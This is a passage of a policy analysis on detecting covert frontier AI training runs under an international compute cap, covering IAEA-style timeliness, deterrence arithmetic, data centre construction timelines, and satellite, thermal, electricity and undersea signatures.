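For a cap on training, the end of pre-training is a reasonable date for the harm. If a run lasts three months, confirmation takes a month and response takes two weeks, suspicion must arise within the first six weeks. With an M of 12 months, the chance of this is 12%, compared with 22% if confirmation and response were instant. If the same observers can also detect 18 months of preparation, the chance falls only from 83% to 80%. Slow procedures therefore reduce the chance of timely detection much more when the system has to catch the run itself.

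The IAEA has used a similar test for decades. Its safeguards glossary defines "conversion time" as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for either material in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It uses these times to decide how quickly inspectors need to notice a diversion. The IAEA's term "detection time" refers to the time available to notice a diversion, so it differs from the detection lag, which is the time that noticing takes.

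The IAEA's estimates assume that the violating state has all the necessary facilities and has already tested the processes and the bomb's non-nuclear parts. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a definition in which the state has also planned its steps to keep the risk of discovery low until it has at least one device. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that the chips, site and software are ready, so the length of the run would correspond to conversion time. An operator who starts from a saved checkpoint or a published model has less left to do, like a state that holds metal rather than spent fuel.

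The IAEA also separates abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a bomb's worth of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. Interim inspections can reveal abrupt diversion, but protracted diversion may show up only when inspectors reconcile the material accounts for a whole period. An agreement on AI would need both kinds of check, because an operator might take over a whole cluster for a few weeks or a small share of it for a year.

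Even for nuclear material, it is not clear that inspectors meet their own standard for timely detection. A working paper from NPPP (2014), a non-proliferation project at the University of Texas, found considerable doubt about whether the IAEA could detect the removal of a bomb's worth of material in time, even at the fairly small number of fuel facilities then operating. Responding to a detected violation may be a bigger problem. Ifft, in a working paper on arms control, calls response probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If a training run takes 90 days, a few months of diplomatic argument would use up any time gained by detecting it early.

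### When a moderate chance of discovery is enough

Observers don't need to catch every run if the risk of discovery stops most operators from starting one. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell make this idea precise in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), which studies protocols that let parties who distrust each other compute something together without revealing their private data. Earlier work mostly assumed either that everyone follows the protocol or that a cheater will do anything. Aumann and Lindell add a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught.

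Some cryptographic protocols have a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum chance that the other parties notice an attempt to cheat. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it. If one copy has been tampered with, the chance of catching it is 1/2, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε is 9/10. This takes far less computation than making cheating impossible, but a cheater who isn't caught may get everything they wanted.

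How high the chance of discovery, p, must be depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain from cheating undiscovered and R the loss on discovery. A risk-neutral operator, who cares only about the average outcome, has no reason to cheat if

p ≥ G ÷ (G + R)

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that the penalty must be at least 9 times the gain if p is 10%, and 19 times if p is 5%. At the 22% from the example above, the penalty must be at least about 3.5 times the gain, and at 83%, about a fifth of the gain.

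This condition assumes that discovery cancels the gain. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on accountability in supply chains, points out that if the cheater keeps the gain, the penalty must exceed G ÷ p. With an 83% chance of discovery, the penalty must then be more than 1.2 times the gain, instead of a fifth of it, and even if discovery is certain, the penalty must be larger than the gain. Once a run has finished, it is more realistic to assume that the cheater keeps the gain, because weights are easy to copy and hard to confiscate.

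The p in these formulas is also the chance that a penalty follows, which is lower than the chance that someone notices. If observers find 83% of violators but governments punish only half of those, p is about 41%. The analogy with cryptography is weakest here, because Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol accuse a party only if it cheated, and satellite analysts can't guarantee that. An operator who knows that most alarms are false can dismiss a correct accusation as another false alarm.

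The argument for moderate detection also fails if the gain is large enough. If an operator expects the model to be worth ten times the worst penalty anyone could impose, p has to be at least 91% to deter the operator, which for a 90-day run means an M of about 37 days. A state might also expect a powerful model to protect it from punishment, and would then fear discovery only before the run ended. The foreword to Krass's 1985 book on arms control verification accepts that total certainty is unobtainable, and asks what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. A few hidden missiles might change little, but even one undetected training run would be too many if it could give its owner a decisive advantage.

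Nobody knows whether any run would be that valuable, but a government will act on what it believes. Baker adds that weak verification gives states another reason to cheat: fear that a rival will do so first. A government with that fear weighs the penalty against what it would lose by coming second, and may accept odds of being caught that it would refuse if it trusted the others to comply.

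## How long data centres take to build, and how much warning that gives

A large data centre usually takes much longer to build than a model takes to train, so a hidden project's preparation may give observers more time than the run itself. The argument for watching construction goes like this:

1. A frontier training run needs a very large data centre.
2. A data centre of that size takes one to several years to build.
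3. Outsiders can see the building work.
4. Observers can therefore find the project long before the first training step.

The argument that construction gives early warning is strong for a gigawatt campus on open land, but much weaker for smaller runs and for operators who already have a suitable building. Frontier runs have tended to last about 90 days, so eighteen months of visible construction is about six times as long as a typical run.

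### From bare land to running chips

A developer first needs land and permits, and outsiders see little of this step. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, leaves it out of its estimates of building times because it is mostly private and often handled by third parties. The first sign visible from above is usually bulldozers clearing the ground. Epoch AI's *Methodology* dates the clearing, the start of each building and the finished roofs at one Texas site using only a series of free satellite images.

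Electricity now limits speed more than anything else. According to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, but the average wait for a grid connection has reached four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The utility has to study the new load, plan and build lines and substations, and get regulators to approve them. Many developers avoid the wait by generating their own power on site, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site in the United States takes 18 months to start operating with its own power and 30 months with grid power.

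These grid figures differ partly because they are counted from different points. The four years begin when the developer asks the utility for a connection, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues count from when the developer announces the project or starts building. The request could therefore give the earliest warning, but only to someone who can read the utility's records, which in a covert state project would be the state itself.

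The shell and cooling equipment follow, and the chips arrive last. Epoch AI assumes that computing starts 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks of chips and connect them. If an image taken after those 150 days shows no cooling or power equipment, Epoch moves its estimated start date later. Installing the chips can be quick. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025 and had a building with about 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips running by late September.

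Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the average time to first operation is 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They have less confidence in the figures outside the United States, where they found fewer comparable projects. Their ten countries do not include China, one of the two states that an agreement would most need to cover.

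Epoch AI has also estimated how the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, grows with the amount a developer spends on computing:

| What the developer has to do | Spending on computing | Lead time | Run-lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 | 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months | 2 |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years | 4–8 |
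| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 8–12 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the build time, though it thinks the true figure could be considerably smaller. SynMax claims that the biggest campuses no longer take longer than mid-sized ones and often finish sooner, thanks to prefabricated power units and temporary generators. SynMax has a commercial interest, since it sells satellite data on construction, and it counts only from the start of construction, so it misses the years of waiting for power. But recent cases do suggest that a site's size is a poor guide to how much warning it will give.

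### Colossus, Abilene and Hyperion

xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, is the standard example of speed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux factory. By 11 August, 25,000 H100s were running, and by 2 September there were 100,000, drawing 139 MW. That is 131 days from the road to the full first phase, slightly more than the 122 days usually quoted. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, another Epoch AI analysis, note that 16 months would normally count as very impressive for a project like this.

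xAI managed it by reusing a building and bringing in mobile gas generators, after utilities had told the company to expect a wait of years. Cleanview, an energy research firm, contrasts the resulting four months with waits of more than five years in parts of the eastern United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits, and they treat the case as unrepresentative for that reason. A state would have no trouble with its own permits, so it might find the method easier to copy than a rival company would.

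xAI then built Colossus 2 around another existing building nearby. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began at the end of February 2025, the site had 239 MW of computing by mid-October and 946 MW by mid-June 2026. Forecasters had expected it to go faster still. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cited an analysis by the firm SemiAnalysis in which a gigawatt was possible nine months after the start, and Quartz (2026) reported a projection of twelve. Epoch AI's dates imply somewhere between 13 and 16 months, counting the power for cooling.

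Abilene is closer to a normal project at the frontier. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates land clearing to the end of May 2024 and the first running building to late September 2025, sixteen months later. Six of the eight buildings were ready by September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two followed at the start of November, bringing the campus to 824 MW after 29 months. Sixteen months is the better measure of warning time, because an operator can start training before the campus is complete. Abilene's first building holds 127,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilisation would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 23 days.

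Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how long a site takes to build when it depends on new power stations. Meta started clearing land in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated in September 2026, projects that the first phase will open in January 2028 with 1,632 MW, a little over three years after the start. Epoch AI assumes that three gas turbines will be completed at the same time. The Next Web reported that the whole campus, which Meta has since enlarged to 5 GW, should be operational by 2030.

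The next table converts these dates into run-lengths. Its last column counts from the date Epoch AI first recorded seeing cooling equipment at the site.

| Site | Visible work began | First phase running | Run-lengths of warning | After cooling appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | August 2024 | 1.2 | no date recorded |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
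| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | January 2028 (projected) | 12.3 | 6.9 |

The last column matters because building sites look much the same whatever is being built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellites may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, and names cooling as a possible key difference. An analyst who didn't already know about the Abilene site would have seen two large sheds under construction for a year. When chillers made the first building recognisable as a data centre, it was about three months from running. The actual warning was probably somewhat longer, because detailed images are sporadic and the chillers may have been there for weeks before one was taken. An analyst with access to permits and power contracts could also have identified the site earlier.

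The companies behind these four sites were not hiding them. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, existing databases and social media, and only then examines images (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). The cases are good evidence that analysts can follow a building project once they know where it is, but much weaker evidence that they would notice an unannounced one. The warning in the table is only useful if somebody notices the site.

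Observers also need some of the warning time to confirm a suspicion and respond. The month for confirmation and two weeks for response assumed earlier add up to about six weeks, or half the length of the run. If observers had first suspected Colossus 2 when its chillers appeared, they would have been ready to act about when the first chips came on, with the whole run still ahead. At Abilene, they would have been ready six weeks before the chips came on.

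### Where the construction warning disappears

Whether a frontier run needs a very large site depends on what counts as frontier. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s and 42 MW, and many existing sites are bigger. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW for computing, an average of about 160 MW each. The Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*) and could finish the same run in 36 days without any new construction.

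A 10^27 FLOP training run needs about 325,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 90 days. At least five sites in the United States already have more than twice that. China seems to have less capacity, though it is catching up. In *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, Epoch AI estimates that a campus ByteDance may use has 123,000 H100-equivalents, so the same run would take about eight months there. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, which would cut the time to two and a half months.

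No existing site could do 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. That takes about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2, the largest site, has 1.5 million and would need about 200 days. Unless the operator accepted a longer run, it would have to build a new site on the scale of Hyperion, with new power stations to supply it. Berg and Ho, who considered a US government project with a 7.4 GW cluster, cite an estimate, based on past projects, that power plants above 3 GW take about five years to build. They think a government could cut this time sharply by taking over gas plants that companies have already planned, or by requisitioning power from nearby stations. Their analysis sets secrecy aside, and it's hard to imagine a government redirecting that much electricity to one place without the utilities, their customers and foreign intelligence agencies noticing.

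Construction gives no warning of small training runs. According to Epoch AI, a run of around 10^24 FLOP can be done on rented chips, which cloud companies can make available within days. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training at this size altogether, so cloud companies could not legally rent out chips for it. But a few hundred hidden chips, which fit in a room, would be enough.

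How large a training run can be without warning from construction depends on whether the operator has to build a site. If it does, the limit is roughly 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, below which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to become unreliable. A site of that size can do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the operator already owns suitable sites, the limit is what the largest of them can do, currently a few times 10^26 FLOP for the Chinese campuses above and several times 10^27 for the biggest American ones.

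That second limit is rising fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an overview updated in November 2026, reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. Each new campus is another place where someone could later do a forbidden run without building anything. Construction monitoring is therefore most useful to an agreement that sets a high threshold and starts soon. Since better algorithms push regulators towards lower thresholds over time, construction monitoring will probably matter less the longer an agreement lasts.

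### Sites built before an agreement

The most obvious objection is that a state could build its data centres before signing an agreement. China has many data centres that might be suitable for a secret training run. TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* reported that data centres there often sat idle, as local governments moved capacity to areas with more demand.

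The usual reply is that an agreement should begin with a census, in which each state declares its AI data centres and others check the list against current and archived satellite images. The archived images let analysts see construction that nobody was watching at the time, so a state that put up a 100 MW data centre two years before signing would still have to explain it. Negotiating a treaty also takes time, during which other governments would have good reason to look closely at anything under construction.

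How well this works depends on how complete the census is. The best public one, by Epoch AI, listed 86 sites in September 2026, covering an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Epoch AI deliberately concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least 100 MW in the United States, with a lower threshold elsewhere, and it says smaller sites are harder to find. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but the missing 56% belongs mostly to companies with no particular reason to hide, and a state planning to cheat would choose its sites more carefully than they do.

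If the census misses a site that already has chips, construction gives no warning, and observers can only detect the run itself. If the site is an empty building, the operator still needs chips. Buying tens of thousands takes roughly half a year and installing them about three months, so the warning could be up to three run-lengths, though it would come from purchases and deliveries rather than from anything visible on the ground. If the operator already had chips in storage, the warning would be about one run-length.

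### Factories that already have power

The second difficulty is that an operator may not need a new building or a new grid connection. A steelworks or car plant already has a roof, a fence and a large power supply, and its electricity bills were high before any chips arrived. Colossus 1 shows that a factory can be converted, and OpenAI's partners are using a Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, that already has a connected substation. Using an existing grid connection would remove the slowest stage of the process.

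But converting a factory still changes it. Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so a site with tens of megawatts of them needs cooling equipment that an ordinary factory doesn't have, and most of it has to go outdoors. The post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests also watching for building permits, new leases and upgrades to electrical systems. These are useful for detecting a company's project, but a state could keep the permits secret, leaving analysts with signs such as chillers, deliveries and a steelworks that has stopped shipping steel. They could look for such changes only if they already had some reason to track that factory, and a large industrial country has thousands of factories.

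The existing power supply also limits how much computing a site can support. Epoch AI expects Lordstown to reach no more than 0.3 GW. That would power roughly 230,000 H100s, enough for 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the limit seriously constrains only projects above about 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 1 got past a similar limit by adding substations and turbines, which were easy to see.

Judging by Colossus 1, a conversion gives 1.2 run-lengths of warning if the operator starts training on the first 25,000 chips, or 1.5 if it waits for 100,000. Allowing half a run-length for confirmation and response leaves about one at most. This optimistically assumes that observers notice the conversion on its first day. A covert project might well take longer than Colossus, though, because it would have to restrict who knew about it, whereas xAI was in a hurry and could hire freely. Nobody has published a time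 for a secret conversion, so the Colossus figure is a fast example rather than a prediction.

### Declared sites that grow

An operator could also declare a data centre honestly and then expand it beyond the declared size. Meta's Hyperion campus has grown in the open, but it gives some idea of what outsiders can catch. In December 2024, Meta announced a $10 billion project on 2,250 acres. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Meta had since quietly bought another 1,400 acres. In March, Meta agreed with the power company Entergy to add seven gas plants to the three already planned. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* later announced that the campus would have 5 GW for computing. By then, reporters had found the land purchase, and the power deal had made the scale fairly clear.

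An expansion like this gives at least as much warning as a new site. If the enlarged campus opens in 2030, the February report came almost four years ahead, or about fifteen run-lengths. Adding a single building at a site that already has power takes less time. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings at Abilene took about as long as the first, sixteen months from land clearing. An analyst who ignored the site until the roof was on would usually still have 150 days of warning, or 1.7 run-lengths.

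Extra chips inside a declared building are much harder to catch. Epoch AI says its estimates of a site's computing power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site like Abilene, with 824 MW, that margin is hundreds of megawatts. The 32,500 H100-equivalents for a 10^26 run are about 3% of Abilene's chips, too small a discrepancy for any satellite estimate to reveal. An operator could also replace old chips with newer ones. Abilene uses about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's projection for Hyperion works out at about 0.4 kW, so two years of better chips could double a building's computing capacity without any change to its power supply or structure.

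Baker and colleagues propose several checks for undeclared chips in a declared data centre. In design information verification, which the IAEA uses at nuclear plants, inspectors would compare the building with its plans to check that it has no hidden room full of undeclared chips. Cameras would show whether anyone brings in or removes chips, and suppliers' records would show whether the site had bought more equipment than its declaration explains. All of these checks need the owner's or the supplier's cooperation, and they would have to be in place before the extra chips arrived. Without them, adding chips to a declared hall gives no construction warning, because it requires no construction.

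## What satellites, heat and power use reveal

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and their cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts can use these images to estimate how much computing a site could do, even though the chips are hidden inside the building. Heat and electricity measurements can suggest whether the chips are running, but they rarely show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

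### From fans to chips

AI data centres need conspicuous cooling equipment because their chips sit so close together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips uses over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Fans and air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it from the chips towards chillers or cooling towers outside.

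Analysts look for this equipment alongside rows of diesel backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Warehouses can be as large as data centers, but they have trucks and loading bays around their edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In China, a building often covers the substation, so an analyst trained on American sites could miss it.

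Epoch AI turns a count of cooling units into an estimate of computing power. It worked out the capacity of each type of unit from the specifications of hundreds of products, using features such as the number and width of the fans. Counting the fans on a chiller takes images in which a pixel covers 30 cm or less. The rest is arithmetic:

computing power of the site = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

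number of chips = computing power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead)

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, which by this method can remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. Cooling towers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so the computers use somewhat less power than this. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site at its peak draws 1.2 times as much power as its computers do, which would leave between 175 and 210 MW for computing.

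For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network. By this estimate, a 700-watt chip needs about 1.2 kW, and a building with 190 MW for computing could run about 156,000 of them.

Analysts usually can't see which chips a building holds, so Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner had bought by the previous quarter. Getting the type wrong can cause a larger error than miscounting a fan. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has 170 MW of power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, while the Nvidia chips at Abilene use about 0.8 kW. If Horinger secretly held chips as efficient as Abilene's, the same cooling equipment would serve about 210,000 H100-equivalents.

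### How large the errors are

The cooling model has a twofold margin of error to allow for differences in how operators run the same unit, but it has been more accurate than that in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of it. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those figures after finding larger errors, though, so its estimates would probably be less accurate at a site without such figures.

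Misidentifying equipment causes much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but for now the model does not cover it.

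The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's method gives a range of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus 1, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. The substations allowed a more precise estimate. One new substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, and the utility later announced that xAI would receive an additional 150 MW. Combining sources narrows estimates considerably. For the Abilene campus, Epoch AI used six sources, which put each building between 139 and 190 MW, and chose 147 MW as its estimate.

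Errors of this size matter for a cap on training mainly when a site's capacity is close to a legal limit. At 40% utilisation, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the capacity estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the run could take from 21 to 41 days, and the site would belong on an inspection list either way.

### Measuring a known site and searching for an unknown one

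Satellite images are a very good way to check what a company says about a site. In October 2024, Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman that it said would be running by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcements with free satellite images and found that workers had not finished laying the foundations that month. The steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Khazna had meanwhile moved the completion of its first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

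The analyst knew where to look because Khazna had announced the location. Neither the Federation nor Epoch AI says how long sites had been under construction when analysts first found them, but Ajman gives a rough idea. An image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards there, with some storage units and vehicles but nothing to suggest a data centre. Khazna announced the project on 15 October, so anyone who waited for the announcement started more than five months late. A covert project would not be announced, so the delay could be much longer.

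Analysts can find a site if they know roughly where it is. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and saw that the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

Searching all of China would mean covering about 5,000 times the area of Madison County. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so photographing the whole country once would cost at least $144 million, and images sharp enough to show fans cost more. A sensible search would skip deserts and mountains, and use free images to spot new clearings before buying detailed ones. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, so they would probably run short of analysts' time before money.

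The searchers would also have many legitimate sites to check. *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the US think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024. Epoch AI's worldwide list had 99 at the end of November 2026. 404 Media reported that the list covered 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, and a year later Epoch AI put the figure at 45%, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. Epoch AI still finds most sites through public reports.

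Wasil and colleagues think that software trained on satellite images could substantially improve the search for AI facilities, as it has begun to do for nuclear sites. The Federation of American Scientists considers the idea mostly conceptual so far, because the software would need a great many training images and would have trouble telling data centres from other industrial buildings. Both could be right, but a treaty that relied on such a search today would depend on a method nobody has demonstrated.

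### Whether heat shows that a site is running

Once a site is complete, ordinary images reveal little about what happens there. A photograph can show from the cars in the car park that staff are present, but not what the computers are doing or how fast the fans are turning. Thermal cameras look more useful. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat is difficult to mask.

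Older thermal satellites show little detail. Landsat 8, a US government satellite, has a thermal resolution of 100 metres, so each measurement averages the temperature of a hectare, including any cool roof or car park next to the chillers. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres and works by day and night. Each of its pixels covers about one eight-hundredth as much ground, so it should be able to pick out a row of chillers.

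Clouds and the time between satellite passes delay detection. Landsat 8 passes over the same place every 16 days, and its thermal camera can't see through cloud. If cloud hides a site on half of the passes, the average wait for a clear image is about 24 days, and the satellite would get about three clear images during a 90-day run. It would pass over only once or twice during a 30-day run, with a 50% chance of no clear image from one pass and 25% from two. Commercial satellites can take images more often, but somebody generally has to order them, and so must already suspect the site.

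The evidence that thermal satellites can tell a busy data centre from an idle one is thin. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays nearly constant all day, because the chips and the cooling never stop, but they give no measurements. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images to determine whether a site is operating, but it takes them with drones, which a foreign government could not fly over a secret facility without permission.

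A high-resolution thermal satellite could probably distinguish a 100 MW site at full load from one that is switched off. Intermediate loads would be harder to interpret, since Epoch AI estimates that a normal AI data centre draws only 60–80% of its capacity on average. Heat also doesn't reveal the type of work, because chips serving a popular chatbot can give off as much heat as chips training a forbidden model.

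### Electricity

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. That is a large load for a single site, but too small to show up in national statistics. By Epoch AI's figures, 30 GW is about 2.5% of China's average generation and 90% of Britain's, so 130 MW would be about 0.01% of China's and 0.4% of Britain's. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have compared electricity use with reported growth to argue that China exaggerated its GDP, but those economists were looking for discrepancies across an entire economy.

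Heavy industry also makes individual sites harder to identify. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW around the clock. A 130 MW data centre uses as much power as a small smelter producing 80,000 tonnes a year. Both draw power steadily, unlike an office or a shopping centre, so an analyst with only monthly consumption data would struggle to tell them apart without other evidence, such as whether the site ships any aluminium.

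Smaller clusters are harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think this is probably too little to help find a secret data centre. They also note that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. After two years at that rate, computing that had needed 130 MW would need only about 50 MW. A search that uses a fixed power threshold will therefore miss larger and larger runs over time.

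An operator that generates its own power leaves fewer traces in grid records. In July 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists, one substation at Colossus 1 could supply 8 MW and another, rated at 150 MW, was still to come. Anyone judging the site by its grid connection would have expected a small one, but xAI was bringing in gas turbines to power a large one. The turbines were easy to see, however. Local permits covered 15 of them, and aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI removed the extra turbines after residents complained.

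Gas use also leaves a record. A 130 MW plant that turns 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about three-quarters of a million cubic metres of gas a day, and a pipeline operator would have to know about that. Nuclear power is less conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart think a state could generate substantial power covertly, because reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. No state is known to have used one this way.

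### Who holds the grid data

The local utility usually knows about a new site first, and in an open country it may make that information public. The Memphis utility published a map of the Colossus 1 substations with their capacities on 9 July 2024, eleven weeks after the first visible work and a month before the first chips ran. Regional grid operators in the United States also report large new loads. A domestic regulator could ask for meter readings, which many utilities collect at least hourly, and could have them within days.

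A foreign observer can get grid data only if the country publishes it, shares it under an agreement, or fails to protect it. Wasil and colleagues distinguish passive energy monitoring, in which spies obtain grid data, from active monitoring, which uses devices to measure activity on the grid. They give no figures for how long detection would take. An agency that already has access to a utility's computers might notice a new load within days or weeks, but breaking in could take months, and the agency would need some reason to pick that utility. A measuring device has to be near the right power line, so it can help confirm a suspected site but is little help in finding one.

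An agreement could shorten the delay by requiring each state to share electricity readings for every connection above, say, 10 MW. Monthly bills would reach observers one to two months after the electricity was used, a large part of a 90-day run. Hourly readings sent automatically would remove most of that delay. Either way, a state running a covert project could falsify the figures, so observers would need satellites or sensors to check them.

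Even complete readings give only a rough picture of what the site did. An observer who knows how much energy the site used and what type of chip it ran could in principle estimate the number of operations, but Wasil and colleagues doubt that such coarse measurements would catch more than large violations.

### Why training makes power draw swing

Power draw is one of the very few outside signatures that can sometimes reveal what type of work a site is doing. In synchronous training, all the chips work through a step together, then exchange results before any starts the next step. They draw close to full power while calculating and much less while they wait for the exchange or for the cluster to save a checkpoint. Because tens of thousands of chips do this together, the whole site's power draw can rise and fall sharply within seconds. Meta's paper on Llama 3 described swings of tens of megawatts,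 large enough to strain the grid.

Chips that answer users' questions start and finish at different times, so the swings in their power use mostly cancel out. Their total load tends to rise and fall slowly with the hours when people are awake. A detailed power record could therefore help distinguish this work from training, at least at a site that does only one of the two.

A satellite can't record these swings because it captures only a moment, and the water in the cooling system smooths out the heat from such short changes long before it reaches the air. An instrument would have to sample the site's own supply line several times a second, which requires access to the substation or a sensor close to the cable. Farther away, the signal mixes with everything else on the grid, including the electric arc furnaces at steelworks, whose loads also swing rapidly. Operators also have ordinary reasons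 to smooth out the swings, which are hard on equipment and cause problems for utilities. Rapid swings are therefore some evidence of training, but a steady load does little to rule it out.

### Data centres under the sea

Putting chips underwater would remove the cooling equipment that analysts look for. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser's *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026) estimates that a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 MW. This estimate is slightly higher than Scher and Thiergart's for the same number of chips because it allows for more networking and newer, denser hardware.

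The existing projects are far smaller. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 and ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial sites. Its newest, near Shanghai, was using 2.3 MW in May 2026 and is not completely submerged. A cluster the size of the study's would need 65 to 87 times as much power as the Shanghai site.

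Maintenance might stop an undersea data center, but power and cooling would not, because undersea cables already carry gigawatts and cold water is plentiful. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, and technicians fix many common faults in such clusters by unplugging a part, cleaning it or replacing it. Microsoft's undersea capsule had only about an eighth of the failures of a comparable site on land, but nobody could repair what did fail until the capsule came up. Optical connections, which fail often in large clusters, would not benefit from the capsule's dry nitrogen as servers do. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-funded state that cared more about secrecy than cost or speed could make an undersea data center work.

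According to the study, heat would be a poor clue to the cluster in most places, because the sea mixes the warm water so thoroughly that the surface would usually warm by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant is about 30 times as large and releases its water at the surface. In calm, shallow water such as a lake, the study's calculated rise is 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which should be noticeable. HotSat-2's sharp images don't help much, because the satellite lacks the infrared channels needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

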